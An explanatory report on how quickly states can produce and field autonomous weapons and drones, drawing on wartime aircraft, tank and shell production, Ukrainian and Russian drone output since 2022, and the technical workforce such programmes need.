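# How Fast Militaries Can Produce and Field Autonomous Weapons, and the Technical Staff They Need

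## What is being counted: autonomous weapons, production rates and technical staff

An autonomous weapon is one that, once activated, can select and attack targets without further action by a person. Armed forces have owned some for decades. *Mapping the Development of Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (Boulanin and Verbruggen, 2017) found that most were defensive systems, which fired by themselves only when an attack came too fast for a human to respond. The war in Ukraine has since given armies a reason to want autonomous weapons in bulk. Both sides use very large numbers of cheap drones and jam the radio links that steer them, so a drone is much more useful if it can finish its attack without a link.

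It is hard to estimate how quickly a determined state could build and field large numbers of autonomous weapons, or how much a shortage of technical staff would delay it. The Carnegie Endowment (2026), a Washington think tank, expects AI to spread through the US military less easily in physical machines such as drones than in intelligence analysis. Most published figures measure production and staffing only indirectly. Officials count remotely piloted drones, manufacturers quote what their factories could make with enough funding, and auditors count vacancies in a ministry although many of the engineers work for its suppliers.

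### From the piloted drone to the weapon that finds its own target

The definition above is American. The Department of Defense's *DoDD 3000.09* (2023), its directive on autonomy in weapons, applies the term to any weapon that can "select and engage targets" with no more help from its operator after someone has activated it. A weapon that an operator watches and could stop still counts, as long as it needs no further input to attack. The Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2026) says the directive sorts weapons mainly by the operator's role, and much less by how advanced the technology is. Other states have not agreed to this definition or any other. In June 2026 the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) ordered an update of the directive within 90 days. No revision seems to have come out, so the 2023 wording is the best available.

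The first-person-view (FPV) drone is at one end of the range. It is a small drone whose pilot sees through its camera and usually flies it into the target with an explosive on board. CSIS's *Ukraine’s Future Vision and Current Capabilities for Waging AI-Enabled Autonomous Warfare* describes how crews turn the same airframe into a bomber, a scout or a radio relay by swapping components. The directive does not cover munitions that an operator guides by hand, which seems to exclude plain FPV drones, so a country can make millions of them without adding to its stock of autonomous weapons.

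The next step is terminal guidance, in which the pilot flies towards the target and picks it out, and software steers the last part of the flight, even if jamming cuts the link. Simple versions lock on to a patch of pixels and lose it when the target passes through shadow or behind a treeline. A Ukrainian developer, Azhnyuk, told the Kyiv Independent that his newer software keeps track of the target because it recognises the target itself. According to the newsletter Trench Art, this kind of AI guidance became widespread in Ukraine's FPV drones from 2025 and reached its mid-range strike drones in 2026. Under the directive, all of these are semi-autonomous because a person still chooses the target. In Euromaidan Press' *Killer robots don’t exist yet but Ukraine and Russia are getting closer*, a programmer in Ukraine's National Guard who helps build them calls the result "task-level autonomy".

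The operator of a semi-autonomous weapon may choose one tank or one particular formation of tanks. An order to attack "any tank of this model" is too general, and a weapon that searches for targets on such an order is autonomous. The distinction can become unclear within minutes. Just Security's *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul* describes a drone swarm sent against a tank formation that scouts saw 20 minutes earlier. By the time the swarm arrives, the tanks have scattered. The directive doesn't make clear whether a person has selected those targets if the drones then search for them one by one.

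The most autonomous weapons find their own targets. Israel's Harpy could do this in the early 1990s, but it attacked radars, which are much easier to find than a tank under trees because they transmit. The best-documented recent case is Russia's V2U. CSIS's *How Russia Is Building a Sovereign Drone Ecosystem for AI-Driven Autonomy* judges that Russia has "likely" used it in combat as a fully autonomous drone. Ukrainian specialists who examined intercepted V2Us found no equipment for operator control, but they did find enough onboard computing power to run target-recognition software. That is decent evidence that the drone acts alone, though it comes from one side in a war. It does not show how well the V2U chooses targets, and CSIS mentions civilian casualties. It also does not show that such weapons are common. Azhnyuk thought full autonomy was feasible in one-off demonstrations but saw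 no prospect of "massive deployment" yet.

Some weapons can operate more autonomously than militaries allow. The Altius drones of the US company Anduril can find and track targets and could apparently carry out a whole attack, but Just Security reports that an operator has to approve each strike, so the military runs them as semi-autonomous weapons. This difference greatly affects estimates of how fast militaries can field autonomous weapons. Boulanin and Verbruggen found that autonomy depends primarily on software, and Ukrainian firms already sell it as an add-on for many kinds of drone. A state with 100,000 terminally guided drones might therefore turn some of them into autonomous weapons by updating their software and changing its orders, without building any new drones, though the converted drones might not hit the right targets.

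Announcements also make autonomous weapons harder to count. When the Pentagon launched its Replicator programme in August 2023, it promised "multiple thousands" of autonomous systems within 18 to 24 months. Klare (2023) reported in *Pentagon Plans Mass Autonomous Weapons Deployment* that some of them would only carry out surveillance, so the promised total includes unarmed systems that should not be counted as weapons.

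### Five stages from factory to front

Even when everyone agrees on the type of drone, "10,000 drones" can refer to the count at any of five stages. The invented figures below follow one year's batch through those stages.

| Stage | What it counts | Drones | Why the number fell |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capacity | what the factories could make | 10,000 | |
| Output | what they make | 7,500 | a shortage of motors stops the line for three months |
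| Delivery | what reaches the buyer | 7,000 | 500 are still in the maker's warehouse at the end of the year |
| Acceptance | what passes inspection | 6,300 | one in ten fails |
| Fielding | what trained units can use | 4,200 | there are crews and chargers for only two-thirds |

A minister who announces 10,000 drones and a general who complains of having 4,200 could both be right, because they are counting at different stages. The effect of extra money also depends on the stage where it is spent. A second factory would raise capacity to 20,000, but output would stay at 7,500 without more motors. More motors would raise output, but the additional drones would join the 2,100 already waiting for crews.

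Real figures show the same gaps. The Australian Army Research Centre puts Ukraine's 2025 output of FPV drones at 4.5 million and says manufacturers had the capacity to double that in 2026 if they received foreign funding. Comparing the 2026 capacity with the 2025 output would make production appear to double even if it had not increased.

Fielding, the last stage, is the one that matters in a war, and it has the fewest public numbers. The directive defines it as making a weapon available for operational use, as opposed to tests or exercises, and requires the armed services to certify that operators have been trained. According to the Congressional Research Service, senior US officials have not publicly confirmed that the country has any lethal autonomous weapons, although the law now requires a yearly report to the defence committees of Congress on those it approves and deploys.

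### Annual multiplier and doubling time

Growth figures come in several forms, and it helps to turn them all into one. The annual multiplier, m, is one year's output divided by the output of the year before. If growth is steady, output rises by a factor of m^(t/12) in t months. Setting that factor equal to 2 and solving for t gives the doubling time:

doubling time in months = 12 × ln 2 ÷ ln m

If an industry's output multiplies by 2.8 each year, it doubles about every 8 months (12 × ln 2 ÷ ln 2.8). If it multiplies by 1.3 each year, doubling takes about 32 months (12 × ln 2 ÷ ln 1.3). Two countries that both start at 10,000 drones a year and grow at these rates would be making about 220,000 and 22,000 drones a year after three years.

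Percentage increases need care because the doubling time they imply depends on the period chosen. The Moscow Times (2026) reported that Russia's combined output of aircraft and drones was 117% higher in April 2026 than a year earlier. Output was therefore 2.17 times as high, which implies a doubling time of about 11 months. The rise was 78% over the first four months of 2026 and averaged 68% in 2025, which implies doubling times of about 14 and 16 months. The Russian statistics office published no absolute numbers, so outsiders cannot separate the drones from the aircraft.

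A low starting point inflates growth rates even more. The Australian Army Research Centre reports that Ukrainian firms made about 5,000 drones in 2022 and 4.5 million FPV drones in 2025, and calls this an increase of 900 per cent. Its figures actually show a 900-fold increase, which is nearly tenfold every year and a doubling time of less than four months. Most of that growth reflects how few drones the firms made in 2022, so it is a poor guide to how fast an industry already making millions could grow.

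### What a crash programme can speed up

In a crash programme, a government puts speed ahead of cost and ordinary procedure. Within weeks, it can place orders large enough for suppliers to risk investing, give the programme priority access to scarce parts and test ranges, and suspend procedures that would otherwise take months.

The United States is attempting something of this kind now. *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command* (Vincent, 2026) reports that the Pentagon has given itself until 1 October 2027 to bring a new headquarters for drone warfare to its first working capability. Its leaders want special purchasing powers from Congress, but according to the memo, the defense secretary can delegate existing powers if Congress does not act. The White House memorandum tells agencies to use special hiring and pay authorities. The directive itself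 lets the deputy secretary waive, in urgent cases, the senior review that some autonomous weapons need. These measures all concern priority and rules, and none of the milestones that Vincent lists is a number of weapons.

Other steps cannot be sped up simply by ordering it. Factories, and the factories that supply them, take time to build and equip. *How Fast Could Robot Production Scale Up?* (Denain and Rivière, 2026) therefore bases its estimates for drones and other robots on comparable products, factory construction times and the supply of components. Training is slow because the instructors have to come from the same small group of experienced operators that the fighting units want to keep. Some work also has to be done in sequence. Klare quotes Brett Darcey of the drone maker Shield AI, who in 2023 called it "dangerous" to design a combat drone's software before the aircraft existed.

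None of these limits is permanent. In three months a government can do little more than add shifts at existing plants, but in three years it can build new ones. An estimate of what a crash programme could achieve is therefore of little use unless it states the period it assumes.

### Who does the technical work

The technical workforce consists of the engineers, scientists, software developers and skilled technicians who work for a military, a defence ministry or their suppliers. It divides into four groups, and people in one group cannot easily do the work of another.

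Before a supplier has much production capacity, its engineers design the drone, write its software and set up the production line. Their work continues afterward because people still have to modify and retrain drone software for new or complex surroundings, according to the Institute for the Study of War's *The Battlefield AI Revolution Is Not Here Yet*. Many engineers with the right skills have never worked on weapons. Boulanin and Verbruggen found in 2017 that civilian firms led in autonomy and often had little interest in military contracts.

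Factory workers turn capacity into output. The group includes the technicians who keep the machines running and find the faults before an inspector does.

A ministry needs civil servants at the start to write and award contracts, and again at delivery to test and accept what arrives. It can hire contractors for some, but not all, of this work. Only government employees and serving members of the forces may sit on the working group that advises on reviews of autonomous weapons, so a ministry can't fix a shortage there by hiring contractors.

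Uniformed specialists make fielding possible by operating and repairing the weapons, loading the mission data and teaching others. The Pentagon memo set 4 December 2026 as the date for directing the services on career fields for robotics, which suggests that US forces do not yet have an established career field for this work.

In the invented batch, the 2,100 drones without crews and chargers need uniformed specialists, and the 700 rejects call for better manufacturing or design. Recruiting AI researchers would fix neither problem. The reserve of outside AI experts that the White House has ordered could help with software and testing, but it would not increase the supply of drone mechanics.

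### The evidence and its weak points

Nine kinds of evidence bear on how fast all this could go, each with one main weakness.

- Records of past production surges, such as aircraft and tanks in the Second World War, are long and detailed, but those products did not depend on software to choose their targets.
- Figures for wartime drone output come mostly from governments and manufacturers with an interest in large numbers, and nearly all the drones in them have pilots.
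- Purchasing records show what a ministry ordered and paid for, and seldom whether any unit could use it.
- Supply-chain studies can identify a part that only one country makes, but not how soon a substitute would appear if a government would pay any price.
- Tests involve small numbers of weapons under conditions that the testers chose, without an enemy who adapts.
- Forecasts depend heavily on which past industry the forecaster takes as the model.
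- Personnel audits count the people whom a government employs and mostly miss those who work for its suppliers.
- Surveys of technologists record what people expect to do in peacetime, which may not be what they would do in a war.
- Histories of how states mobilised scientists rest on a handful of cases, most of them from world wars that put whole economies under government direction.

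## Past production surges: aircraft, tanks, synthetic rubber and artillery shells

In May 1940 President Roosevelt asked for 50,000 new military aircraft. US factories completed 450 that month. Monthly output first reached an annual rate of 50,000 in August 1942, 27 months after the request, and was 9,086 aircraft in March 1944.

Past surges in aircraft, tank and shell production provide evidence about manufacturing but little about software or training, because none of these weapons was autonomous.

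### US aircraft, 1939 to 1944

The Army Air Forces' wartime statistics, in the chapter *Aircraft and Equipment*, count factory acceptances, a late step between capacity and fielding. They include experimental aircraft and some that the United States paid for in Canada. The annual totals begin in 1940, but the Aerospace Industries Association's *Aviation Facts and Figures 1945* (1945) gives production of 143 military aircraft in January 1939. Acceptances in January 1940 were 255, so output was already growing by a factor of about 1.8 a year, doubling about every 14 months, before Roosevelt made his request.

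| Year | Aircraft accepted | Annual multiplier | Doubling time | Heavy bombers among them |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1940 | 6,028 | | | 61 |
| 1941 | 19,445 | 3.2 | 7 months | 318 |
| 1942 | 47,675 | 2.5 | 9 months | 2,615 |
| 1943 | 85,433 | 1.8 | 14 months | 9,524 |
| 1944 | 95,272 | 1.1 | 76 months | 15,173 |

Growth in aircraft output slowed every year as the base got larger. The totals also combine aircraft that were easy to build with ones that were hard to build, and the mix changed. Trainers made up nearly half of the aircraft built in 1941, but only 8% in 1944. Heavy bomber output grew more than eightfold in 1942, while total output grew only two and a half times, because the bomber plants were just starting production. Drone counts have the same problem, since a simple FPV drone and a long-range drone that finds its own targets each count as one.

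Monthly output peaked in March 1944 and had fallen by more than a quarter by December, as the government began to cut orders. The 76-month doubling time for that year therefore doesn't mean that the factories had hit a physical limit.

### Willow Run: three years from decision to volume

Ford's bomber plant at Willow Run, Michigan, is the famous case of a car maker building aircraft. Charles Sorensen, a Ford executive, said the company would build one B-24 heavy bomber an hour, and it eventually did.

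The Army sent Ford letters of intent on 21 February 1941, and the company broke ground on 18 April, according to a *Chronology* of the plant and its workers' housing. The Washtenaw Voice's *Ypsilanti's oldest claim to fame* counts eight sets of changes to the aircraft's design between September 1940 and December 1941, while Ford was still planning the parts and the building. These changes hurt Ford more than they would have hurt an ordinary aircraft maker, because Ford's methods depended on a fixed design and each change required slow and expensive alterations to the assembly line.

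The *Chronology* dates Willow Run's first B-24 to 10 September 1942, while The Washtenaw Voice puts it a few months earlier. The Army accepted only 24 of the plant's bombers in 1942. Critics began calling the plant "Will it Run", according to the Henry Ford museum's *Willow Run Bomber Plant*. Senator Harry Truman, whose committee was looking for waste in war production, visited in April 1942 and February 1943. Ford's managers told him about the design changes, but he was unimpressed.

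Labour was the other problem. Officials and Ford had assumed that workers would commute. In August 1942 state police evicted workers who were camping near the plant in crowded, unsanitary conditions. The federal government planned a permanent town of 6,000 homes, cut the plan to 2,500, then switched to temporary housing. The first family apartments opened in August 1943, two months after employment at the plant had peaked at 42,506. Ford had to replace young men lost to the draft as well as add workers. Women came to make up about a third of the staff, and the plant continually trained new workers, including riveters, in its classrooms.

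In April 1943 Ford agreed to move some of the work to subcontractors. That August the Army Air Forces confronted the company about the schedules it kept missing. The plant still delivered 1,291 bombers that year and 3,991 in 1944. It reached a rate of one every 63 minutes in March 1944, according to the *Chronology*, or in April, according to the museum. That rate counts only working time, and the plant ran two nine-hour shifts six days a week. Averaged over every hour in April, its output of 453 bombers was one every 95 minutes. By June 1944 the plant had a third fewer workers than a year earlier, partly because subcontractors now did some of the work.

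Willow Run produced its first aircraft about 19 months after the letter of intent and reached full volume after about 37. Consolidated, which had designed the B-24, delivered 1,123 of the bombers from San Diego in 1942, compared with Willow Run's 24. It stayed ahead in 1943 with 2,345, and Willow Run overtook it only in 1944. On this precedent, a state that starts new factories on the day it decides to rearm would fight for well over a year with whatever its existing producers could make, and the new factories' output would then determine the eventual total.

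### Tanks and synthetic rubber

Denain and Rivière compare growth before and after wartime demand arrived for several other products. US tank output grew by a factor of 2.57 a year before and 4.47 a year after, when it doubled every five to six months. Soviet tank output grew by a factor of 1.32 a year before and 1.91 a year after, when it doubled about every 13 months. Much of the American growth came from car factories that the government switched to making military vehicles. The two countries' circumstances differed too much for these rates to show which industry performed better. The Soviet Union already had a large tank industry before the war and had to move much of it east, away from the German army. The United States had built very few tanks before 1940, and its factories were not being bombed.

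Synthetic rubber gives less reason for optimism. The United States needed it urgently after Japan seized the plantations of Southeast Asia, and government money was plentiful. Output had been flat, then multiplied by 4.65 a year, which is even faster than tanks. Yet the industry took four years to build because it started from almost nothing, and even rapid growth takes years to turn a tiny output into a large one. A country that makes 1,000 tonnes of something and needs 100,000 would wait three years at the same growth rate.

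Tank makers could start with car plants, machine tools and people who knew how to assemble vehicles, while rubber makers had to build a chemical industry. An established drone maker expanding production is in roughly the same position as the tank makers, but a country that has to start making a drone part it has always imported may be closer to the position of the rubber makers.

### Artillery shells since 2022

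These surges happened eighty years ago. The best recent test of how fast production can grow is the 155 mm artillery shell, the standard heavy round of Western armies, which became scarce almost immediately after Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine. In 2023 OSW, a research centre in Warsaw, estimated that Ukraine was firing 25,000 to 40,000 shells a week and that the whole European Union could make at most 230,000 a year, enough to supply Ukraine for six to nine weeks.

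A basic 155 mm shell should be easy to make in quantity, because it is an old design with a forged steel body, explosive inside and a fuse on top. US factories were making about 14,500 a month when the war began. In early 2024, the Army set targets of 60,000 a month by that October, 75,000 by April 2025 and 100,000 by October 2025, according to The Defense Post's *US Army Q4 Plan to Produce 100,000 Artillery Shells Delayed*.

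The Army missed all three targets. Output of 155mm shells reached 40,000 a month in the summer of 2024 and was still at that level a year later, when Minadeo (2025), in *Army's 155mm production rate stalls*, reported that the date for the final target had moved to spring 2026. Around that time, the Army's armaments chief predicted in Defense One's *Army expects to make more than a million artillery shells next year* (2025) that the goal would slip by only a few months. In March 2026 the rate was 36,000, according to an audit by the Pentagon's inspector general reported in Breaking Defense's *Army well short of 155mm ammo production goal* (2026).

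Output therefore doubled about every 20 months until the middle of 2024 and then stopped growing. Over the whole four years, it grew by an average of 26% a year, a doubling time of about three years. US aircraft output grew faster than that in every year from 1940 to 1943.

The audit traces much of the shortfall to the plants that forge the steel bodies.

| Plant | Bodies planned per month | Bodies made per month, March 2026 |
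|---|---|---|
| Scranton, Pennsylvania | 35,000 | 15,000 |
| Mesquite, Texas | 30,000 | 0 |
| Wilkes-Barre, Pennsylvania | 21,000 | 21,000 |
| Ingersoll, Canada | 15,000 | about 10,000 |
| Total | 101,000 | about 46,000 |

Scranton fell behind because it had trouble upgrading its equipment. The Army ordered the Mesquite plant in November 2022, spent $469 million on it and held an opening ceremony in May 2024. By March 2026, 40 months after the order, the plant had not produced a single shell body that met the specification. Willow Run took less time to go from a letter of intent to producing a bomber an hour.

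Shortcuts meant to save time seem to have caused much of the delay. The contractor, General Dynamics, proposed to buy machinery designed for an older shell, the M107, and adapt it to the slightly longer and heavier M795. The Army knew the process was unproven. It agreed because the machines were already available and it expected adapting them to be quicker than ordering new ones, according to audit passages quoted in *New $500M Artillery Shell Plant Failed To Produce Any 155mm Parts* (Altman, 2026). It also gave General Dynamics the work without a competition, as an addition to an existing contract. The company was missing milestones within seven months, and it has since decided to replace the machinery and spend $200 million of its own money.

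The supply of steel bodies does not fully explain the limit on shell output. Task & Purpose notes that the plants that fill the shells work faster than those that forge them, yet the forges produce 46,000 bodies a month and only 36,000 rounds are finished. Unless the auditors counted the two differently, some other step must also be limiting output. Explosives and propellants are a plausible candidate. In *Energetics, propellants limiting factor for army munitions goals despite funding*, an Army official told Roaten that they were a continuing problem. In Defense Daily's *Army’s Goal To Build 100,000 155mm Rounds Per Month Delayed To Mid-2026*, an Army spokesman cited supply chains and raw materials to explain the later delay.

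The Army now expects to be able to fill 140,000 shells a month by December 2027, but it would also need enough shell bodies to fill. The three working plants could supply 71,000 a month if they all met their goals. The Army's latest plan has Mesquite adding 20,000, instead of 30,000, and suppliers that should be ready by December 2028 adding another 9,000. Under that plan, the supply of bodies would reach 100,000 a month about three years late.

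Europe appears to have done better, though the figures are less certain. The EU funded each step of production separately. It aimed to add enough explosive for at least 800,000 shells a year, enough powder for 1.3 million, and 600,000 casings, and to bring the total above 2 million shells by 2026 (Eunews, 2024). In February 2026 the EU's defence commissioner, Andrius Kubilius, said that production had passed 2 million a year (Interfax-Ukraine, 2026). If EU industry could make 230,000 a year when the war began, output doubled about every 15 months. If it could make 300,000 to 400,000, the range Abramovych (2026) gives in a Radio Svoboda report, output doubled every 18 to 21 months.

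Reports on European shell production do not always distinguish capacity from output. Ukrinform's *Europe boosts ammunition output sixfold* refers to output in its headline, but quotes NATO's secretary general on "annual capacity". The European Commission (2025) also described the 2 million as an objective for capacity, three months before Kubilius called it production. It is reasonably clear that European factories could make 2 million shells a year. They may well be doing so, but that is less clear.

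### How well the comparison holds today

Two things about the 1940s do carry over. One is that governments can turn civilian factories to military work. Denain and Rivière reckon that a US car plant can refit its whole assembly operation in six to ten months, whereas a new factory in the West usually takes two years or more. Conversion matters less in China, where a new plant can be ready in six to nine months. A small drone is also a far simpler thing to assemble than a car. (Willow Run, for all its fame, was a new building on a new site.)

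The other is the power of a state to put war production ahead of everything else. In April 1942 the War Production Board banned all non-essential construction in the United States. Nothing since 2022 comes close, but Washington has shown that it can still move money quickly. CSIS's *Is the Industrial Base on a Wartime Footing?* finds "meaningful progress" since the Pentagon adopted the aim of a wartime footing in November 2025, and counts roughly 10,000 new firms entering the defence market in two years. But Peck (2026), in *Pentagon lacks ‘overarching plan’ for munitions production, watchdog warns*, reports that congressional auditors found no plan linking munitions production and funding to what the forces need. Even routine orders can fall far behind schedule. Peck (2026), in *Production delays snag the US Army’s new 120mm tank shell*, describes a separate audit, which found that the contractor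 had delivered 1.5% of the new tank rounds due between 2021 and 2026.

Economic conditions in 1940 weaken the comparison. The United States was coming out of a depression, with idle plants and millions of people looking for work, so the government could hire machinists without taking them from other employers. A crash programme today would have to bid workers and machine time away from firms that are using them, which is possible but slower and, unless there is a major war, politically harder.

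American aircraft production was also growing well before the United States entered the war. Britain and France were already ordering aircraft from US companies, and from 1941 the Lend-Lease Act paid for more. In November 1941, the month before Pearl Harbor, factories completed more than eight times as many aircraft as in January 1940. Output then rose another fourfold to its peak. Counting only the two years or so from Pearl Harbor to that peak leaves out nearly two years of earlier rapid growth.

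The third objection, probably the most common, concerns modern electronics. *Ukraine, the U.S. Defense Industrial Base, and the Elusive Crisis-Era Munitions Production* (Loidolt, 2025) helps check it by comparing four guided missiles that the Army tried to make faster after 2022. The Stinger, a shoulder-fired anti-aircraft missile, fits the objection. The Pentagon placed an order within 20 days of getting the money in May 2022. But it had not bought a Stinger for 18 years, parts of the missile's seeker were no longer sold and had to be redesigned, and most of the people who knew how to assemble the missile by hand had retired. Officials expected no deliveries before mid-2026.

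Complexity alone does not explain how quickly production can grow, though. Output of the Javelin anti-tank missile rose by only 14% from 2022 to 2024, while output of the PAC-3 MSE, a much more advanced air-defence missile packed with chips, doubled. Loidolt argues that PAC-3 output grew faster because the Army had been buying the missile steadily before the crisis, its suppliers were already working, and extra capacity had already been funded. Loidolt studied only four missiles, all run by one service, and did not pick them at random. Still, the explanation also fits the San Diego bomber plant and the results of a 1982 mobilisation exercise, after which the Pentagon concluded that a six-month surge would produce "only a negligible increase".

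If that is right, a state that already buys drones in bulk every year is best placed to expand production, because it has working suppliers and experienced assemblers. A state with a prototype but no orders would struggle to expand quickly, as Stinger production did, however much it was prepared to spend. Even the first state would face Ford's problem. Mass production is cheapest when the design is frozen, but a drone maker can't freeze its design for long if the enemy finds a new way to jam the drone every few months.

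## Drone production in Ukraine and Russia since 2022

Ukraine has roughly doubled its drone output every year since 2023, even though its makers keep changing their designs. Russia's output seems to have grown about as fast by mass-producing a few models. The war is probably the best evidence on how quickly a determined state can make drones, but it is weaker evidence on autonomous weapons, because nearly all of these drones either have a pilot or fly to coordinates that a person entered.

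### Ukraine's output by year

The growth rates below follow from the totals in Euromaidan Press' *Ukraine will build 7 million drones in 2026*.

| Year | Drones made | Annual multiplier | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 800,000 | | |
| 2024 | 2.2 million | 2.75 | 8 months |
| 2025 | at least 4 million | 1.8 | 14 months |
| 2026 (plan) | 7 million | 1.75 | 15 months |

A Ukrainian deputy defence minister announced the drone production plan for 2026 at a NATO conference. In April the ministry said it aimed to make more than 7 million drones, after making more than 4 million in 2025, according to *Ukraine Eyes Drone Production Topping 7 Million Units* (Wall, 2026). Drone output grew in 2024 and 2025 at rates close to those of US aircraft production in 1942 and 1943, when output was 2.5 and 1.8 times that of the year before.

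The 2025 total is a minimum, and the growth rates are sensitive to it. If Ukraine made 4.5 million drones that year, output roughly doubled in 2025 and would have to grow by a factor of less than 1.6 to meet the plan for 2026.

Sources disagree even more about FPV drones alone. Just Security's *How Ukraine Became a Drone Superpower* puts the 2025 figure at about 3 million, while the Australian Army Research Centre gives 4.5 million. The higher number may be a total for all types of drone. *Ukraine's Drone Economy*, a study by the private intelligence firm Grey Dynamics, also gives 4.5 million for 2025, but for all "unmanned systems", a term that can include ground robots and boats.

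### The count for 2026

Ukraine does not seem to have published a count for 2026 yet. The latest figure comes from Yehor Firsov, a soldier and former member of parliament, who told RBC-Ukraine (2026) in late November that the country would make 8 to 9 million FPV drones in 2026. This is one person's estimate and excludes bombers, fixed-wing drones and interceptors, but it is the most specific one available. If Ukraine made 3 million FPV drones in 2025, output has almost tripled and is doubling about every 8 months. If it made 4.5 million, output is doubling every 12 to 14 months. The uncertainty about the 2025 total therefore affects the estimated growth rate more than the uncertainty about the 2026 total.

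President Zelensky said in June that Ukraine would make about 10 million drones of all types by the end of the year and could double that number, according to Kostenko (2026) in DSnews. By mid-July he was using the present tense: "We make 10 million drones a year." TechRadar's *Ukraine confirms it will produce 10 million drones in 2026* calls the number production in its headline but manufacturing capacity in its text. The president may be right about output, since 10 million drones of all types would be compatible with Firsov's estimate. The higher figure of 20 million is a target, and Struck-Feshchenko (2026), in *Zelensky Says Ukraine Produces 10 Million Drones a Year*, notes that reaching it would take foreign support.

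In October the defence ministry released growth figures without any totals. Ukrinform (2026) reports that the ministry's procurement agency had already ordered 54% more FPV drones than in all of 2025, and that deliveries of them had grown almost 3.7-fold. *Ukraine's drone production jumps 370% in 2026, says defense ministry* (Powers, 2026), in the Kyiv Independent, presents the growth in deliveries as growth in production. A 3.7-fold increase is a rise of 270%, and the figure covers only deliveries to one agency. If national FPV output had grown that much, Ukraine would be making 11 to 17 million a year, more than even the president claims for all drone types combined. The agency is probably buying a larger share of the total, or receiving late deliveries.

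Counts of drone hits provide a rough check on production figures. Ukrainian units earn points for strikes they can confirm on video, and Grey Dynamics reports 819,737 such strikes in 2025. Ukrinform (2026) reports that drones had hit more than 2 million targets in 2026 by 19 November. There was about one hit for every five drones made in 2025 and, on Firsov's estimate, one for every four FPV drones made so far in 2026. These ratios make output in the millions plausible, but they are too rough to show whether it was 7 million or 9 million, because reusable bombers score some of the hits and more units may have been reporting in 2026.

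OSW, the Warsaw research centre, estimated in October 2025 that a brigade used several hundred FPV drones a month and needed around 2,500, according to Euromaidan Press. That is hard to reconcile with an output of 3 million drones a year, which at 500 a month per brigade would supply 500 brigades, far more than Ukraine has. Specialised drone units use many more drones than ordinary brigades, and other units wear drones out in training, but part of the gap is probably drones that left the factory and did not work well enough to fly. Just Security reports that some brigades rework up to half of the drones they receive, and that units sometimes wait months for equipment that is out of date when it arrives.

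### Idle factories and the money to run them

Grey Dynamics reports that Ukrainian drone makers ran at 37% of capacity in 2024. At full capacity they would have made 2.7 times as many drones, if they had had enough parts and workers. Output was still below capacity in 2025, when firms made between 3 and 4.5 million FPV drones. In January 2026, the National Security and Defense Council of Ukraine's *Results of Ukraine's Defense Industry in 2025* (2026) put capacity at more than 8 million a year.

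The main reason was a lack of money. The Ukrainian state is the only large buyer of Ukrainian drones, and until 2026 it did not let makers sell them abroad, so a maker whose state contract ended had no other large customer. Terajima's *Ukraine estimates its long-range weapon production at over $30 billion in 2026* cites two senior officials who said in November 2025 that neither the budget nor allied aid could pay for everything the defence industry could make. They put its capacity at about $35 billion a year. By Grey Dynamics' figures, the ministry had $10 billion for domestic production in 2025. Allies added $6 billion through the "Danish model", under which they pay Ukrainian firms to make weapons for Ukraine's army. Together, these sums would buy about 46% of the industry's estimated capacity.

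Orders were also irregular, and firms hired and invested for contracts that could be cancelled in the next budget revision. Some of the spare capacity was therefore probably only floor space and equipment, without trained staff to run it, and firms in that position can't triple their output within a week of receiving funding.

The capacity claims may be too high. Kyiv is asking allies to pay for production, and its case is stronger if it can point to more idle factories. Adding up what each firm could make also tends to overstate the total, because the firms may not all be able to get enough motors and cameras at the same time, and many of these parts come from China.

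Events in 2026 mostly support the view that a lack of money was limiting drone production. Allies pledged a record $38 billion in February. According to Bagnet, a Ukrainian news site, a state purchasing agency ordered drones worth more than 333 billion hryvnias (about $7.4 billion) in the first half of the year. The whole drone industry's revenue in 2024 was at most 100 billion hryvnias. Output then rose by a factor of 1.8 to 3, if Firsov is right. But Powers reports that €15.4 billion of the EU defence support available to Ukraine by the end of 2026 was still unused in October. That money covers more than drones, but if money were the only limit, the government would presumably have spent more of it.

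### How the industry grew

Ukraine had fewer than ten drone makers in February 2022 and more than 500 by 2026. Over 160 of them make FPV drones, according to the National Security and Defense Council of Ukraine's *Ukrainian Defense Industry* (2026). Starting production was easy because an FPV drone costs $300 to $400 and a few people can assemble one from commercial parts in a workshop. Grey Dynamics reports that volunteers and small workshops built a substantial share of the 1.5 million FPV drones that Ukraine made in 2024, and judges that losing these producers would reduce numbers without reducing capability. Larger firms also grew. TAF Drones, for example, raised its output nearly sevenfold in 2024.

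Ukraine's government got the best results when it interfered least. New certification rules in December 2024 delayed deliveries and gave officials more paperwork to manipulate. From January 2025 the defense ministry instead gave brigades $60 million a month to buy whatever suited their missions. It later let units spend points earned from confirmed hits in an online shop that lists over 4,000 products. Manufacturers see data on how their drones perform and can change a design within weeks instead of months. By April 2026, 95% of drone units were using the points system, which had delivered 181,000 items that year for about $1,700 each. These items were a small part of the country's output, but firms could learn from the orders which designs crews wanted.

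This way of buying has drawbacks. In August 2025 anti-corruption investigators found kickbacks of up to 30% of contract value in purchases of drones and jamming equipment. Quality also varies between makers. Kryzhanivska (2026), in *Ukraine Drone Brief*, reports that Ukraine has been approving two or three new models every day. At that rate it adds 700 to 1,100 models a year, many of which need their own spare parts and some retraining.

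Interceptor drones, which Ukraine uses to bring down other drones, show how fast the industry can take up a new type. Ukraine made 100,000 of them in 2025, according to its National Security and Defense Council. Just Security reports that firms were making up to 1,000 a day by early 2026, a rate that would produce 365,000 in a year if sustained.

Ukraine expanded drone production while losing engineers. Just Security reports that more than 120,000 IT and engineering professionals have left the country since 2022, and that one large defence company in Kyiv has more than 700 unfilled technical jobs. Many of those who stayed had worked for software and electronics firms that sold services abroad before the war. The government exempts some engineers from the draft. The shortage evidently did not stop firms from assembling millions of simple drones. It could matter much more for autonomous weapons,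 where software is a larger part of the work, but how many such projects are waiting for programmers cannot be determined from the output figures.

### Russia's FPV drones

Most of what outsiders know about Russia's FPV output comes from Ukrainian intelligence. In May 2026, Oleksandr Syrskyi, then Ukraine's commander-in-chief, said Russia planned to make 7.3 million FPV drones that year and 7.8 million warheads for various types of drones (Romanenko, *Russia deploying additional forces to counter Ukrainian UAVs*, 2026). The General Staff had said in April that the plan was 3 million above the previous year's output (RBC-Ukraine, *Russia plans millions of FPV drones this year*, 2026). These figures imply that Russia made a little over 4 million FPV drones in 2025 and planned to make about 1.7 times as many in 2026, a rate at which output would double in 16 months.

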